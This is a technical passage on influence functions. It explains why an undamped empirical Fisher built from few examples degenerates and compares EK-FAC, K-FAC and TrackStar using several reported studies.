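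If the N training gradients are linearly independent and EF is used without damping, the influence score gₘᵀEF⁺gₙ equals N when m = n and 0 otherwise, where EF⁺ is the pseudo-inverse. By this measure, every training example influences itself equally and has no influence on the others. Damping avoids this result, but with very strong damping the inverse has almost no effect, and the score becomes a plain dot product of two gradients.

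*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reports such a case, with an EF built from 32 examples for a vision-language model with about 600 million parameters. The matrix had a rank of at most 32, so damping determined the result in almost every direction. Applying the inverse barely changed the direction of the test gradient (the alignment was 0.987, where 1 would mean no change). The researchers chose EK-FAC instead, which keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but re-estimates its eigenvalues. A sampled Fisher with one label for each of the same 32 examples would have the same limit on its rank, so the experiment is not evidence against observed labels themselves.

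The TrackStar method reduces the problem by compressing the gradients before taking their outer products. *Under the Influence* (2026) compares it with K-FAC on language models. Besides using different labels from K-FAC, TrackStar adds the gradients of the queries to its matrix and does not use Kronecker factors.

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested whether a more accurate matrix improves influence scores. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of digits and replaced the Hessian first with the GGN, then with the GGN's diagonal blocks, then with EK-FAC, and finally with K-FAC. More accurate matrices consistently gave better scores. The largest drop in score quality came from K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues, which EK-FAC corrects.

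This suggests that the errors in EF should matter too, although Hong and colleagues did not include EF in the sequence. Their result may not carry over directly to large models. *Under the Influence*, which applies K-FAC to compressed gradients of language models, found that correcting the eigenvalues did not clearly improve the scores, and left the correction out.
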